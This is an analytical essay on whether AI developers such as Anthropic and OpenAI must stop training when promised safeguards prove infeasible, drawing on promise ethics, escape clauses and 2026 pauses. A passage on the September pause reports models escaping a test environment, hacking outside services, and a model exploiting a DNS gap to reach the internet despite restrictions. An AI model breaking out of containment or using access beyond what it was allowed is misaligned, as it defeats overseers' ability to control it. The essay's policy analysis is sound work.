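A developer is also partly responsible for a weak public case, because it can improve its evidence and how it reports that evidence. It could start by reporting degrees of confidence instead of verdicts of "crossed" or "not crossed". METR recommended that Anthropic's survey let staff give any percentage, or at least include an option for a probability below 1%. Test scores can also show a trend before a model crosses a threshold. In Anthropic's virus-planning trials, experts who had Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.32 times as high as those without a model. The figure rose to 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. The trials were not identical, since participants in the last one had four days instead of the two allowed for Claude Opus 4. Even so, a government could learn more from these figures than from three announcements that the models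 had not crossed the threshold.

Developers can also state the assumptions behind their conclusions. Outsiders can test a claim like "The model failed 60 times with these tools and these prompts" much more easily than "We do not believe the model has this capability." In its February report, Anthropic assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated other dangerous kinds of research, so ruling out the first would rule out the rest. METR thought this was probably true, but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly and, ideally, to compare how quickly AI is advancing in different sciences.

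Outside reviewers can find problems that readers of a published report would miss. METR discovered the flaws in the key survey question because Anthropic gave it the questionnaire, which was not public. It also found that Anthropic had overstated the result by claiming that no participant thought the model met the threshold, and it expected the company to correct this. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. It did not do so or remove anything, but METR wants future arrangements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy made reviewers somewhat more independent by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

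Reviewers also need enough time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week with Claude Opus 4.5 and spent at least two or three days of it trying to get dangerous biological help from the model. Another expert had two days. Such short tests can reveal an obvious danger, but they are weak evidence that there is none. When a developer says that it cannot rule out a capability, it may mean only that it cannot do so before its chosen release date. It could postpone the release and keep testing. If more testing would not help, it can still treat the capability as present.

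## Whether infeasible safeguards oblige a developer to stop

A developer that treats a dangerous capability as present needs the matching safeguard, and it may be unable to provide one. "Ought implies can" then removes any duty to provide it. But companies such as Anthropic did not promise the safeguard alone. They promised not to build or release certain models without it, and they may still be able to keep that promise. The argument that they must therefore stop has three premises:

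1. The developer promised either to have the safeguard or not to proceed with the model.
2. The developer is able not to proceed.
3. Inability releases people from a promise only if it leaves them no way of keeping it.

It follows that a developer that cannot provide the safeguard has a duty not to proceed.

Suppose a woman wants a large dog, and her neighbour has small children. She promises him not to get the dog unless she puts up a fence. A builder then tells her that her garden is solid rock and no fence will stand in it. She can still keep her promise by going without the dog. It would be odd for her to bring the dog home and explain that the fence was impossible, because her neighbour was worried about a dog without a fence.

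### The logic of "one or the other"

Let A be having the safeguard and B be not proceeding, and let O(X) mean that the developer ought to bring about X. The argument then has the form

O(A or B); A is impossible; therefore O(B).

Logicians usually take O(X) to be true when X happens in all the best courses of action open to someone. On that reading, O(B) follows from O(A or B) when A is impossible. If all the best courses open to the developer include A or B, and none includes A, then all include B. Similarly, when someone owes one of several things and one becomes impossible, section 265 of the German Civil Code generally limits the debt to those that remain.

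In 1941, the Danish philosopher Alf Ross published a puzzle that reveals a limit to this reasoning. In the puzzle, a man ought to post a letter. Anyone who posts a letter also posts it or burns it, so the usual logic implies that the man ought to post the letter or burn it. If he then finds that he cannot post it, he clearly has no duty to burn it. The supposed duty to post or burn the letter only followed from his duty to post it, so it disappears when that duty does.

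The argument for stopping therefore works only if the developer promised either to put the safeguards in place or to stop. A company that had promised only to reach SL4 by 2028 would be like the man with the letter. If SL4 proved impossible, the promise would not oblige the company to stop, although the danger to the public might.

Someone could also read the promise as creating two duties. The developer ought to have the safeguard, and if it doesn't, it ought to stop. Philosophers call the second kind of duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, and have discussed it since a 1963 paper by Roderick Chisholm. For example, a man who ought to visit his mother but isn't going to ought to telephone her. If the safeguard is infeasible, the developer certainly won't have it, so on this reading too it ought to stop.

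If a developer promised either to implement a safeguard or to stop, then stopping fully keeps the promise, even if the safeguard was feasible. If its first duty was to implement the safeguard, and it had a second duty to stop if it didn't, then stopping only limits the damage from a failure it may still have to explain.

The two-duty reading also gives the developer a possible defence. Suppose the duty to stop arises only when the developer violates its duty to have the safeguard, much as a contract might penalise a supplier only if it is at fault. If "ought implies can" removes the first duty, the developer has not violated it, so the second never arises. This would be a good defence if the companies had promised to stop only when they were to blame for lacking a safeguard. But the Seoul commitments require signatories to stop if mitigations "cannot be applied", and Williams and Freund describe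 Anthropic's old policy as a commitment to pause if the company "couldn't implement" the mitigations in time. Both commitments apply when the developer is unable to put mitigations in place, so that inability can hardly release the developer from them.

### How firm the promise was

Anthropic summarised its old policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection, which fits the first premise well. OpenAI made a similar promise in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach the High level of capability, and also during development for those that reach Critical. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had therefore committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further protections.

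A developer might reply that documents of this kind were never firm promises, and that a company that drops a commitment is revising a draft. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described companies' if-then commitments as often "relatively vague" and noted that the companies had labelled them early, exploratory or preliminary. He compared them to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases to learn from its faults.

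Some Anthropic employees, however, seem to have described the policy as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees had told him so more than a dozen times. He also recalled employees saying they were ready to pause if they could not protect Anthropic's models against state-backed hackers. This is one critic's recollection, but Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

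A company that labels its policy "preliminary" warns readers that the policy may change, not that the company may disregard the current version. Anthropic can fairly say that it replaced its policy rather than disregarded it. It had always reserved the right to make changes, and in February 2026 it had not found that any of its models had crossed a threshold requiring ASL-4 security, so its duty to stop had not yet taken effect. This answers a charge of promise-breaking better than infeasibility does, but it does not depend on "ought implies can", because a company that could easily have provided the safeguard could give the same answer.

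It also has a drawback, because a promise that the company can rewrite whenever it likes is worth little to the public. Karnofsky denies that Anthropic could change its policy that freely. He began pushing for the change in February 2025 and describes the process as long and effortful. But the public had no part in that process and could not have counted on it being slow.

Companies have continued to make "safeguard or stop" statements since the rewrite. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote of AI self-improvement without human involvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). On 30 November, in an essay described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote that it would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of their future, and that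 all leading developers should be prepared to promise the same.

Amodei published his own proposals for legislation on the same day. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they include "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Under such a law, a developer that couldn't make the improvements would have to stop. The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's view that developers should accept limits together, but Amodei evidently doesn't think a company should be free to carry on because a safeguard is infeasible.

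### Clauses about rivals

Safety frameworks release developers from their promises in some circumstances. METR proposed a model escape clause in 2023, when it introduced the idea of such policies. Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, reproduces the clause in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow clause for an "extreme emergency", which the company broadened in its second version, as Williams and Freund explain. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

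| Clause | When the developer may use it | What the developer must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| METR's model clause (2023) | Other developers' continued progress poses an unacceptable risk, and the developer has exhausted other ways of preventing it, including campaigning for regulation | Tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it is using the clause and that its own progress is no longer safe; work with governments on limits for everyone, itself included |
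| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | A clearly bad actor is so reckless that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent, and AI would help to prevent it | Consult governments; publish its reasons as far as possible |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | Another developer has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models; invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate |
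| OpenAI (2025) | Another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have really changed; announce the adjustment; judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |

The clauses vary greatly in strictness. METR's would require a company to tell the public, or at least the authorities, that its own work was dangerous. Google DeepMind's wording is so loose that its framework is hardly a promise, which weakens the first premise in its case, although Google also signed the Seoul commitments.

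All five depend on what other developers do, and none of them mentions a safeguard that the company finds infeasible. With such a clause, the developer's promise has the form

A, or B, or (R and C),

where R means that a rival is behaving as the clause describes, and C means that the developer does what the clause demands in return. If A is impossible and there is no such rival, only B is left, and the developer has to stop. If there is such a rival, the developer may choose between stopping and doing C. Infeasibility removes one of the options in both cases, but it never adds one. A developer that wants to proceed without the safeguard therefore has to show that its rivals have met the condition.

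Anthropic might have been able to show this in February 2026, but it rewrote the policy instead of using its clause. Karnofsky gives several reasons. He expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and lead rivals to conclude that developers can scrap their commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. Staff would also have had to work with two incompatible plans, one containing the old policy's required safeguards and the other more realistic goals. Williams and Freund add that a company relying on the clause would be tempted to argue that it was adding little to the total risk, even when that was untrue.

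These are sensible worries about how the clause would have worked, but they do not suggest that Anthropic was unable to use it. By rewriting the policy, Anthropic also avoided having to acknowledge the risk publicly and make a serious effort to persuade the government to act, as the clause would have required. The new policy keeps part of this. Karnofsky says that if Anthropic goes ahead with high-risk systems, it must use its Risk Report to compare its safeguards with those of its rivals and describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

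Karnofsky has also changed his mind about METR's clause. He now thinks tests would reveal danger less clearly than the clause implied, and he would soften its language about "unacceptably high" and immediate risks. Softer language would make the clause easier for an honest company to use, since such a company could seldom be sure that the risks were so high. But it would also let a company carry on while admitting much less.

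### The pauses of 2026

The second premise is that a developer is able not to proceed. Williams and Freund assume this of Anthropic, since they list keeping the commitment and "actually" pausing as one of its three options. Whether any company would choose to pause is a separate question. In February 2026, Karnofsky did not believe that any leading developer would "unilaterally pause or slow AI development (by a significant amount)" because of a safety framework. Within six months OpenAI had paused part of its work, and several other stops followed.

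| Announced | What the company stopped | Length | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Varied; much of it still on hold on 18 August | Moving the work to more secure systems |
| 18 August | OpenAI: one type of training for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
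| 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run of that type | No end date given | More evidence that its safeguards worked and its models behaved well |
| Late September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Closing a security gap and testing the system further |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Meeting its safety standards |
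| 30 November | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Enough progress on safety and security |

The August pauses had two causes. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune. OpenAI also could not rule out that Astra, a separate model, had reached Critical. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release, but continued smaller training runs.

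OpenAI's treatment of Astra followed a safeguard-or-stop commitment quite closely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the new requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better encryption of the model's weights. Work had to stop unless it met them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. A company that lacks a safeguard may therefore be able to stop only the dangerous work and give priority to research that might make its other work safe.

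The September pause followed a single failure on 20 September, when a model in training that was supposed to have no access to the live internet found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety argument for the training had assumed that the model could not get online. In the report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said that it had stopped the affected run, decided never to resume training that model, and then paused its other work with its most capable models. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

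The episode also showed that OpenAI had practical difficulty stopping a run. The affected run did not shut down automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can halt further output from a model in research within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. A developer that promises to stop needs equipment and procedures for stopping promptly, and a large company can easily provide them.

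GPT-6.1 Astra was a finished model that OpenAI had planned to release. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites the delay as an example of the company slowing down when it needs more time to meet its standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

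In August, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But by 26 October it had told investors, in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, that it had recently chosen to delay the first stage of training a new model "for more than a month". Amodei announced the delay publicly on 30 November. He said that no safety incident had caused it and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help develop more capable ones.

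Anthropic used the time for the kind of work its old policy would have required. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, with more than 100 others to follow, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This supports the suggestion that a company can finish a safeguard sooner if it stops other work, because the people who would have been training the next model can help protect it.

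Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. The post still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay was also limited, since Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time.

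The delay is still a reasonable test of the second premise despite that limit, because a safeguard-or-stop commitment rarely requires a complete halt. Under its old policy, Anthropic could have kept selling older models and working on smaller ones during a pause, much as it did in November.

OpenAI said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays" (OpenAI), and that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Investors did not obviously object to Anthropic's delay, since its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. That rise is weak evidence, because a major index was adding the shares on the same day and index funds had to buy them. Still, it counts against the idea that shareholders make any delay impossible.

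### From weeks to years

These events show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks, and can hold back a finished model for longer. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June 2026, and that Amodei later said the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. But in each case the company expected to meet its own condition fairly soon, whereas nobody can say when a stop will end if it depends on an infeasible safeguard. OpenAI had to close a security gap in September, which was much easier than protecting a model against the most capable states.

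In the earlier example, a company was 24 months from a capability threshold and 60 months from the security it needed, so it had to stop for 36 months, about 26 times as long as Anthropic's six weeks. Amodei called even six weeks "substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months, as WPXI reports. A 36-month stop would last three to six times as long as that lead. A company that stopped alone for that long would almost certainly fall well behind and might lose many of its researchers and customers.

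The second premise requires only that the company be able not to build the model. It doesn't require the company to remain a leader or even to survive, and no company has shown that it could survive stopping. A company may run out of the money, staff or technology it needs to build a safeguard, but it needs none of these to stop training a more powerful model. Bankruptcy would be terrible for its owners and employees, and a buyer who had made no promises might take over the work. These are reasons, perhaps very good ones, to doubt that stopping would be worthwhile, but they don't make the company unable to stop.

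There are two exceptions. First, a company can no longer choose not to build a model once it has built it. It may learn only from tests after training that the model has crossed a threshold, and thieves could still steal the weights even if the company never releases the model. Anthropic's old policy allowed for this by requiring the company to delete the weights as a last resort. Deletion is still a way of not proceeding, but it wastes everything the company spent on training, so a developer that waits for test results before deciding whether to stop makes its promise much more expensive to keep.

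Second, a company that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them or add safeguards to other people's copies. If it later finds that the model needed a safeguard, it has no way to keep the promise, and "ought implies can" does remove the duty to keep it. Whether the company is to blame depends on what it knew and had tested before publication.

Neither exception applies to a model that a company has not yet trained. The pauses of 2026 are useful evidence against a weaker claim, that competition is too intense for any company ever to stop voluntarily. They do not show whether a company would stay stopped for years, which depends on its willingness and on how its rivals respond.

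### When stopping would do great harm

The third premise seems doubtful in some emergencies. Imagine a ferry captain who has promised his passengers that he will never sail without a doctor on board. The only doctor in the area moves away, and he cannot find another. Then a wildfire traps 200 people on an island, and his is the only boat near enough to reach them. Most people would say that the captain should sail, even though he could keep his promise by staying in port.

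The captain has a good defence because he cannot fulfil both his duty to keep his promise and his duty to rescue people, and the rescue matters more. His defence isn't inability, since without the fire, the lack of a doctor would give him no excuse for sailing. The third premise therefore still holds, because it concerns only inability and allows other reasons for breaking a promise.

The lack of a doctor does still matter. If one had been standing on the quay, the captain could have taken her along and fulfilled both duties. In the same way, an infeasible safeguard may put a developer in a position where it has to choose between keeping its promise and preventing some harm. But the infeasibility does not tell the developer which to choose. Let S be the expected harm from stopping, P the expected harm from proceeding without the safeguard, and W the importance of keeping the promise, all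 measured on the same rough scale. The developer is justified in proceeding only if

S > P + W.

The safeguard's infeasibility rules out the option of proceeding with it. It says nothing about how large S, P or W is.

Much of Anthropic's case is of this kind. Karnofsky does not think slowing down for years would be a good idea "on the merits", though he can imagine future circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone. Williams and Freund report the company's view that pausing would make it fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. These are claims that S is large. They depend on the argument that one company stopping alone would add to the risk. If that argument fails, the developer cannot use the difficulty of the safeguard as a defence instead.

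A developer that relies on a conflict of duties has more to prove than one that claims inability. Its engineers may be able to show that a safeguard is infeasible, but they cannot show that the world would be worse off if the company stopped. That requires comparing two futures and judging what rivals and governments would do in each. The developer also profits if the conclusion is that it should continue, which is a reason for someone else to check its reasoning.

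The defence is also narrower. The captain may sail to the island and bring people back, but the fire doesn't justify running his normal service without a doctor for the rest of the year. He should take whatever medical supplies he has and warn his passengers that there is no doctor. Similarly, a developer that had to proceed to prevent a greater harm could do only what was needed to prevent it, using the best safeguards available. For example, needing a powerful model to help defend against a reckless rival would not justify selling that model to the public.

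The stricter escape clauses follow this pattern. METR's applies only after a developer has tried other ways of preventing the harm, and the one in Anthropic's first policy applied only to an emergency in which AI would help. Under both, the company should also explain itself to the authorities. A developer that pleads infeasibility instead could go ahead without meeting any of these conditions.

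## Inability that the developer foresaw or caused

The ferry captain lost his doctor through no fault of his own. His excuse would be weaker if he had known, when he made the promise, that she was about to leave, or if he had driven her away by refusing to pay her. A developer that cannot provide a safeguard also has to explain how that happened.

### Waiting at the station

D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, imagine a friend who promises to pick you up from the railway station at five. If an earthquake destroys the road, you would not hold his absence against him. If his car won't start, you could fairly tell him he should never have promised, because he knew it was unreliable. In a third case, the car works, but at four he lends it to his brother for the evening.

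By five, he cannot reach you in any version of the story. If ought implies can, he has no duty at that moment to be at the station, though he may still be accountable for something.

| The promiser | What he can plead | What he has to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Could not have known (the earthquake) | He had no duty to come and was not at fault | Nothing he did before five |
| Knew he might well fail (the unreliable car) | He had no duty to come once the car failed | Promising without a warning |
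| Made it impossible (the borrowed car) | He had no duty to come once the car was gone | Lending the car |

A developer can be at fault in more than one of these ways, for example by promising a safeguard it is unlikely to achieve and then making success even less likely.

Philosophers use the word "tracing" for blaming someone for a failure because of an earlier choice that led to it. The usual example is a driver who is too drunk to brake in time. He is to blame for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Tracing justifies blame only if the person could have foreseen the result, and Manuel Vargas objected in 2005 that people often could not. He described a manager who became unpleasant by trying to seem cool as a teenager, when he had no idea what kind of boss it would make him.

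Tracing can show that someone is to blame for an earlier choice, but not that he now has a duty to do the impossible. Vranas thinks the man who went to a film is to blame for going but has no such duty. A developer could similarly admit that it promised rashly or moved too fast, but deny that it now has a duty to provide the safeguard.

If ought implies can, a developer that cannot finish a promised safeguard in time has no duty to finish it, but it still has a duty to stop, because it can stop. The developer may also be claiming inability too early. A man who misses an appointment because he went to see a film could still have kept it before the film began, and he had a duty not to go in. A developer whose models have not yet crossed the threshold is in the same position if slowing down would give it time to finish the safeguard. If it continues at full speed, it makes itself unable to keep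 its promise, and it has a duty not to do that.

### Sincere and responsible promises

The philosopher John Searle held in 1969 that a person who makes a sincere promise intends to keep it, and that this intention implies a belief that the promised act is possible. Marsili's *Lying by promising* gives a similar account, on which a promise is insincere only if the speaker does not intend to keep it or believes that he won't. The friend with the unreliable car is sincere on both accounts if he means to come and hopes that the car will start, but he may still be irresponsible.

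Condemning every promise that might well fail would be too strict. Brinkerhoff (2021) points out in *The Promising Puzzle* that some of our most important promises might well fail, such as promises to stay faithful or quit smoking. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, defends such promises when keeping them is up to us. His main example is a woman deciding whether to promise to wait for her partner, who is going to war, although she knows many people break that promise. He argues that because waiting is up to her, her reasons for waiting help make it rational for her to believe she will.

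D'Cruz and Kalef reply that someone who makes a promise invites another person to rely on it. The woman therefore needs some evidence that she will do better than most people, such as a plan for resisting temptation. If she has none, she should promise only to try, which tells her partner that she may fail. They give the example of an Olympic luger whose young daughter begs her to promise a gold medal. The luger is fully committed to winning, but she cannot control how well her rivals do, so she promises to try.

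A company that wants to protect its model weights from states resembles the luger, because it cannot be sure that the hardware will be ready or that a government will help. Marušić's defence does not cover a promise to succeed at something so far outside the company's control. But the directors decide whether the company stops training, so Marušić's argument would allow them to promise to stop, even if few companies ever have. D'Cruz and Kalef would ask why this company should be different. A good answer might be that it had given an outside body the power to halt its training.

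Promising only to try to stop would be worse. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, argues that when an act is entirely up to us, promising to try presents a choice as if it depended on circumstances beyond our control. A responsible company could promise to try to build the safeguard and promise to stop if the attempt failed. It could do so sincerely even if it thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed, as long as it intended to stop.

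### What Karnofsky expected

Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when he and METR were promoting responsible scaling policies in 2023, he already thought that if transformative AI arrived very soon, companies could not secure their model weights against states.

He supported such commitments anyway because he assumed that companies knew better than he did what they could achieve, and would object to anything they could not. He also thought that some apparently unachievable goals might prove achievable, since nobody knew how soon powerful AI would arrive, and that it was worth agreeing that the protections were desirable and starting work on them. If AI then arrived quickly and without regulation to enforce the policies, he thought people would eventually "figure something out".

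This is a narrower admission than it may seem, because his doubt was about one scenario. Suppose, purely for illustration, that he had put the chance of very early AI at 50%, with no hope of adequate security in that case, and had otherwise given companies a 60% chance of success. The overall chance would have been

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

A 30% chance is a good reason to try, but someone who promises success at those odds should mention them.

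The doubts Karnofsky expressed in 2023 do not show what Anthropic's leaders believed when they first made the promise, because he began advising the company about a year after it adopted its policy and joined full-time in January 2025. His doubts matter more for the later versions. When Anthropic called its required safeguards achievable in May 2025, he was already working mainly on the policy and pressing for a change, and RAND's doubts about SL5 had been public for most of a year.

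Anthropic later said that it had recognised the difficulty from the start, so it was like the friend who knew that his car was unreliable. The company had some chance of keeping its promise, but it also had good reason to warn people that it might fail.

Anthropic can more plausibly say that politics surprised it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, who wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Karnofsky points out that companies began adopting these policies when the prospects for strong regulation seemed near their peak. Leading scientists had just begun to warn publicly about catastrophic risks, and Britain was about to hold its AI Safety Summit.

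In 2023 it was reasonable to hope that governments would act, but also foreseeable that they might not. Karnofsky had considered that possibility, since it was part of the scenario in which people would have to figure something out.

Karnofsky's account raises the harder question of whether the promise to stop was sincere. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He expected them to work partly because companies would be embarrassed to miss their own standards. If Anthropic's leaders agreed with him and never intended to pause, the promise was insincere by Marsili's test. But Karnofsky was describing his own goals, and at least one Anthropic employee seems to have taken the possibility of a pause seriously.

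### Habryka's warnings and the replies

In 2023, Oliver Habryka argued online with Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, about whether the policy could force the company to pause. Hubinger had written that the security conditions "could trigger a pause all on their own". Habryka replied that the ASL-3 conditions were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it liked. He could not imagine a situation in which the company wanted to continue but could not.

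Hubinger agreed that Anthropic could always meet those conditions with enough time and effort. But it had to meet them before it had a model that required them, so the company would have to wait if the security work was late. He thought there was a reasonable chance of this. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 its probability was about zero, according to thezvi. Anthropic did delay a training run later that year, partly to improve security, but by then it had dropped the general commitment.

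Hubinger had described almost exactly the problem Anthropic later faced with state-proof security, and had said the policy would require a pause. His description is some evidence that people at the company made the promise sincerely. It also makes it harder to argue that nobody had considered what would happen if the security could not be ready in time.

Habryka says he also warned Anthropic's staff more directly. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls repeatedly telling them that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that the company would change its ASL-4 standard before having to meet it. He writes that almost every employee he spoke to dismissed this, and that many told him to defer to Jason Clinton, a senior security official at the company, saying Clinton believed Anthropic was on track.

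This is one critic's recollection of private conversations, and what he reports about Clinton is second-hand. Habryka describes his background in computer security as amateur. He names another researcher who he thinks could confirm his repeated complaints about the issue, and he correctly predicted that Anthropic would change the standard. But the change does not prove that the standard was unachievable, because Anthropic dropped it without first trying to meet it by slowing down. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about what would stop a state, so a security official could reasonably have been more optimistic than Habryka.

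Some Anthropic employees have replied to parts of his criticism. Drake Thomas accepts that the company and many of its staff, himself included, gave a "much more ironclad view of these commitments" in 2023 and 2024 than the new policy reflects. He calls this poor judgement, but he thinks critics have taken Hubinger's remarks out of context. Hubinger says he was answering a complaint that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, not claiming that the policy would never change.

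Habryka compares this to a website that tells a worried user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The comparison answers Hubinger well, because the user wanted to know what would happen to her messages, not just what the policy was that day. It is less fair to Anthropic on timing, since the company announced the change before it had found that any model required ASL-4 security. Neither Thomas nor Hubinger addresses the claim that staff had described that security as on track.

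If Habryka's account is accurate, everyone had a reason to let someone else check whether the commitments were feasible. Karnofsky expected companies to reject goals they could not meet. Staff deferred to their security experts, and outsiders assumed that a company would not have promised something it could not do.

### Who set the clock

A developer that speeds up its research reaches the capability threshold sooner, so it helps to create the deadline that it later misses.

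Anthropic may be open to this criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz considers Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code clearly at the frontier of AI. He quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing that frontier. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may never strictly have promised this, but says it should have known that many people believed it had.

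The deadline in Anthropic's promise depended on its own models crossing a threshold, which a rival could not make happen. The company could reply that if it had held back, another company would probably have reached similar capabilities a few months later. This is a good argument about when the world would get such models, but not about when Anthropic's deadline would arrive. Competition can increase what a company loses by waiting, and may allow the company to use an escape clause.

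Rivals can still make the deadline harder to meet. They publish methods that speed up everyone's research, and their models may help attackers, which makes security harder to achieve. The invented figures below show how to separate these effects from the company's own choices, assuming that security takes 60 months in every case.

| What speeds up the company's research | Months to the threshold | Result |
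|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the original forecast holds | 72 | Security ready 12 months early |
| Methods published by others | 48 | Security 12 months late |
| Those methods and the company's own expansion | 24 | Security 36 months late |

This company could blame others for 12 of the 36 months of delay, since it would have been that late even without expanding. It caused the other 24 by expanding. Even the 12-month delay would not force it to break its promise, because it could postpone training the model. It may have had good reasons for expanding, but the additional delay was still foreseeable and so was not bad luck.

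The commenter aysja complained that *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* does not discuss Anthropic's part in creating the political situation it now describes as an obstacle. Karnofsky replied that he does not think a race is inevitable, and that Anthropic may be able to make one less likely. If so, the company cannot treat the pace of AI development as wholly outside its influence.

### People who relied on the promise

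Liberman (2020) distinguishes three kinds of theory about why people should keep promises. Some appeal to a social convention, others to the expectations that a promise creates, and others to people's power to bind themselves. Reliance matters most in the theories based on expectations. If a promise binds through the speaker's power to bind himself, it can do so even if nobody changed their plans because of it.

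Some people do seem to have changed their behaviour because of Anthropic's commitments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom thezvi quotes, says that the company and its staff used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary policies when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. He thinks it plausible that the company also used them to attract investors, but has not confirmed this.

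Thomas agrees that the policy played some part in recruitment, but thinks that talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more. He says he had been fairly open about thinking a unilateral pause was unlikely. He questions whether the commitments made regulation less likely, because they were meant to show that such rules could work and so make them easier to put into law. He declines to discuss fundraising, but suggests that Anthropic's first major investment round came well before the policy.

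Habryka gives another example in his comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When he told people who wanted America to beat China in AI that China would steal the weights, they replied that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. Another commenter said they had often discussed SL5 with funders and policy specialists and had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy. Habryka answered that he meant people who did not work in computer security.

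He also estimated that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety had moved into plans based on conditional commitments. Karnofsky disagreed, pointing out that interest in testing models for dangerous abilities began earlier and had other purposes. Habryka later conceded that he had overstated how much of Anthropic's own safety work depended on the policy.

Karnofsky accepts that the claims about reliance probably have some truth, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important decisions because of it. It is fair to ask for specifics if someone claims that Anthropic damaged their career. Reliance by policymakers is harder to document, because an official who felt less urgency about regulation after reading a company's promise may leave no record of it.

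Anthropic's right to revise the policy answers some of these complaints. Habryka accepts that the text always allowed changes, so anyone who read it carefully had been warned. But a company can weaken such a warning by saying something different elsewhere. Suppose a landlord's house rules state that he may change them at any time, but he assures a new tenant that she can keep her dog for as long as she stays. If he later bans dogs, he cannot fairly point to the rules, because he encouraged her not to worry about them. If Habryka's account is right, Anthropic employees did something similar when they told him that the policy bound the company. thezvi adds that the first version of the policy suggested a higher bar for changing commitments than the company later applied.

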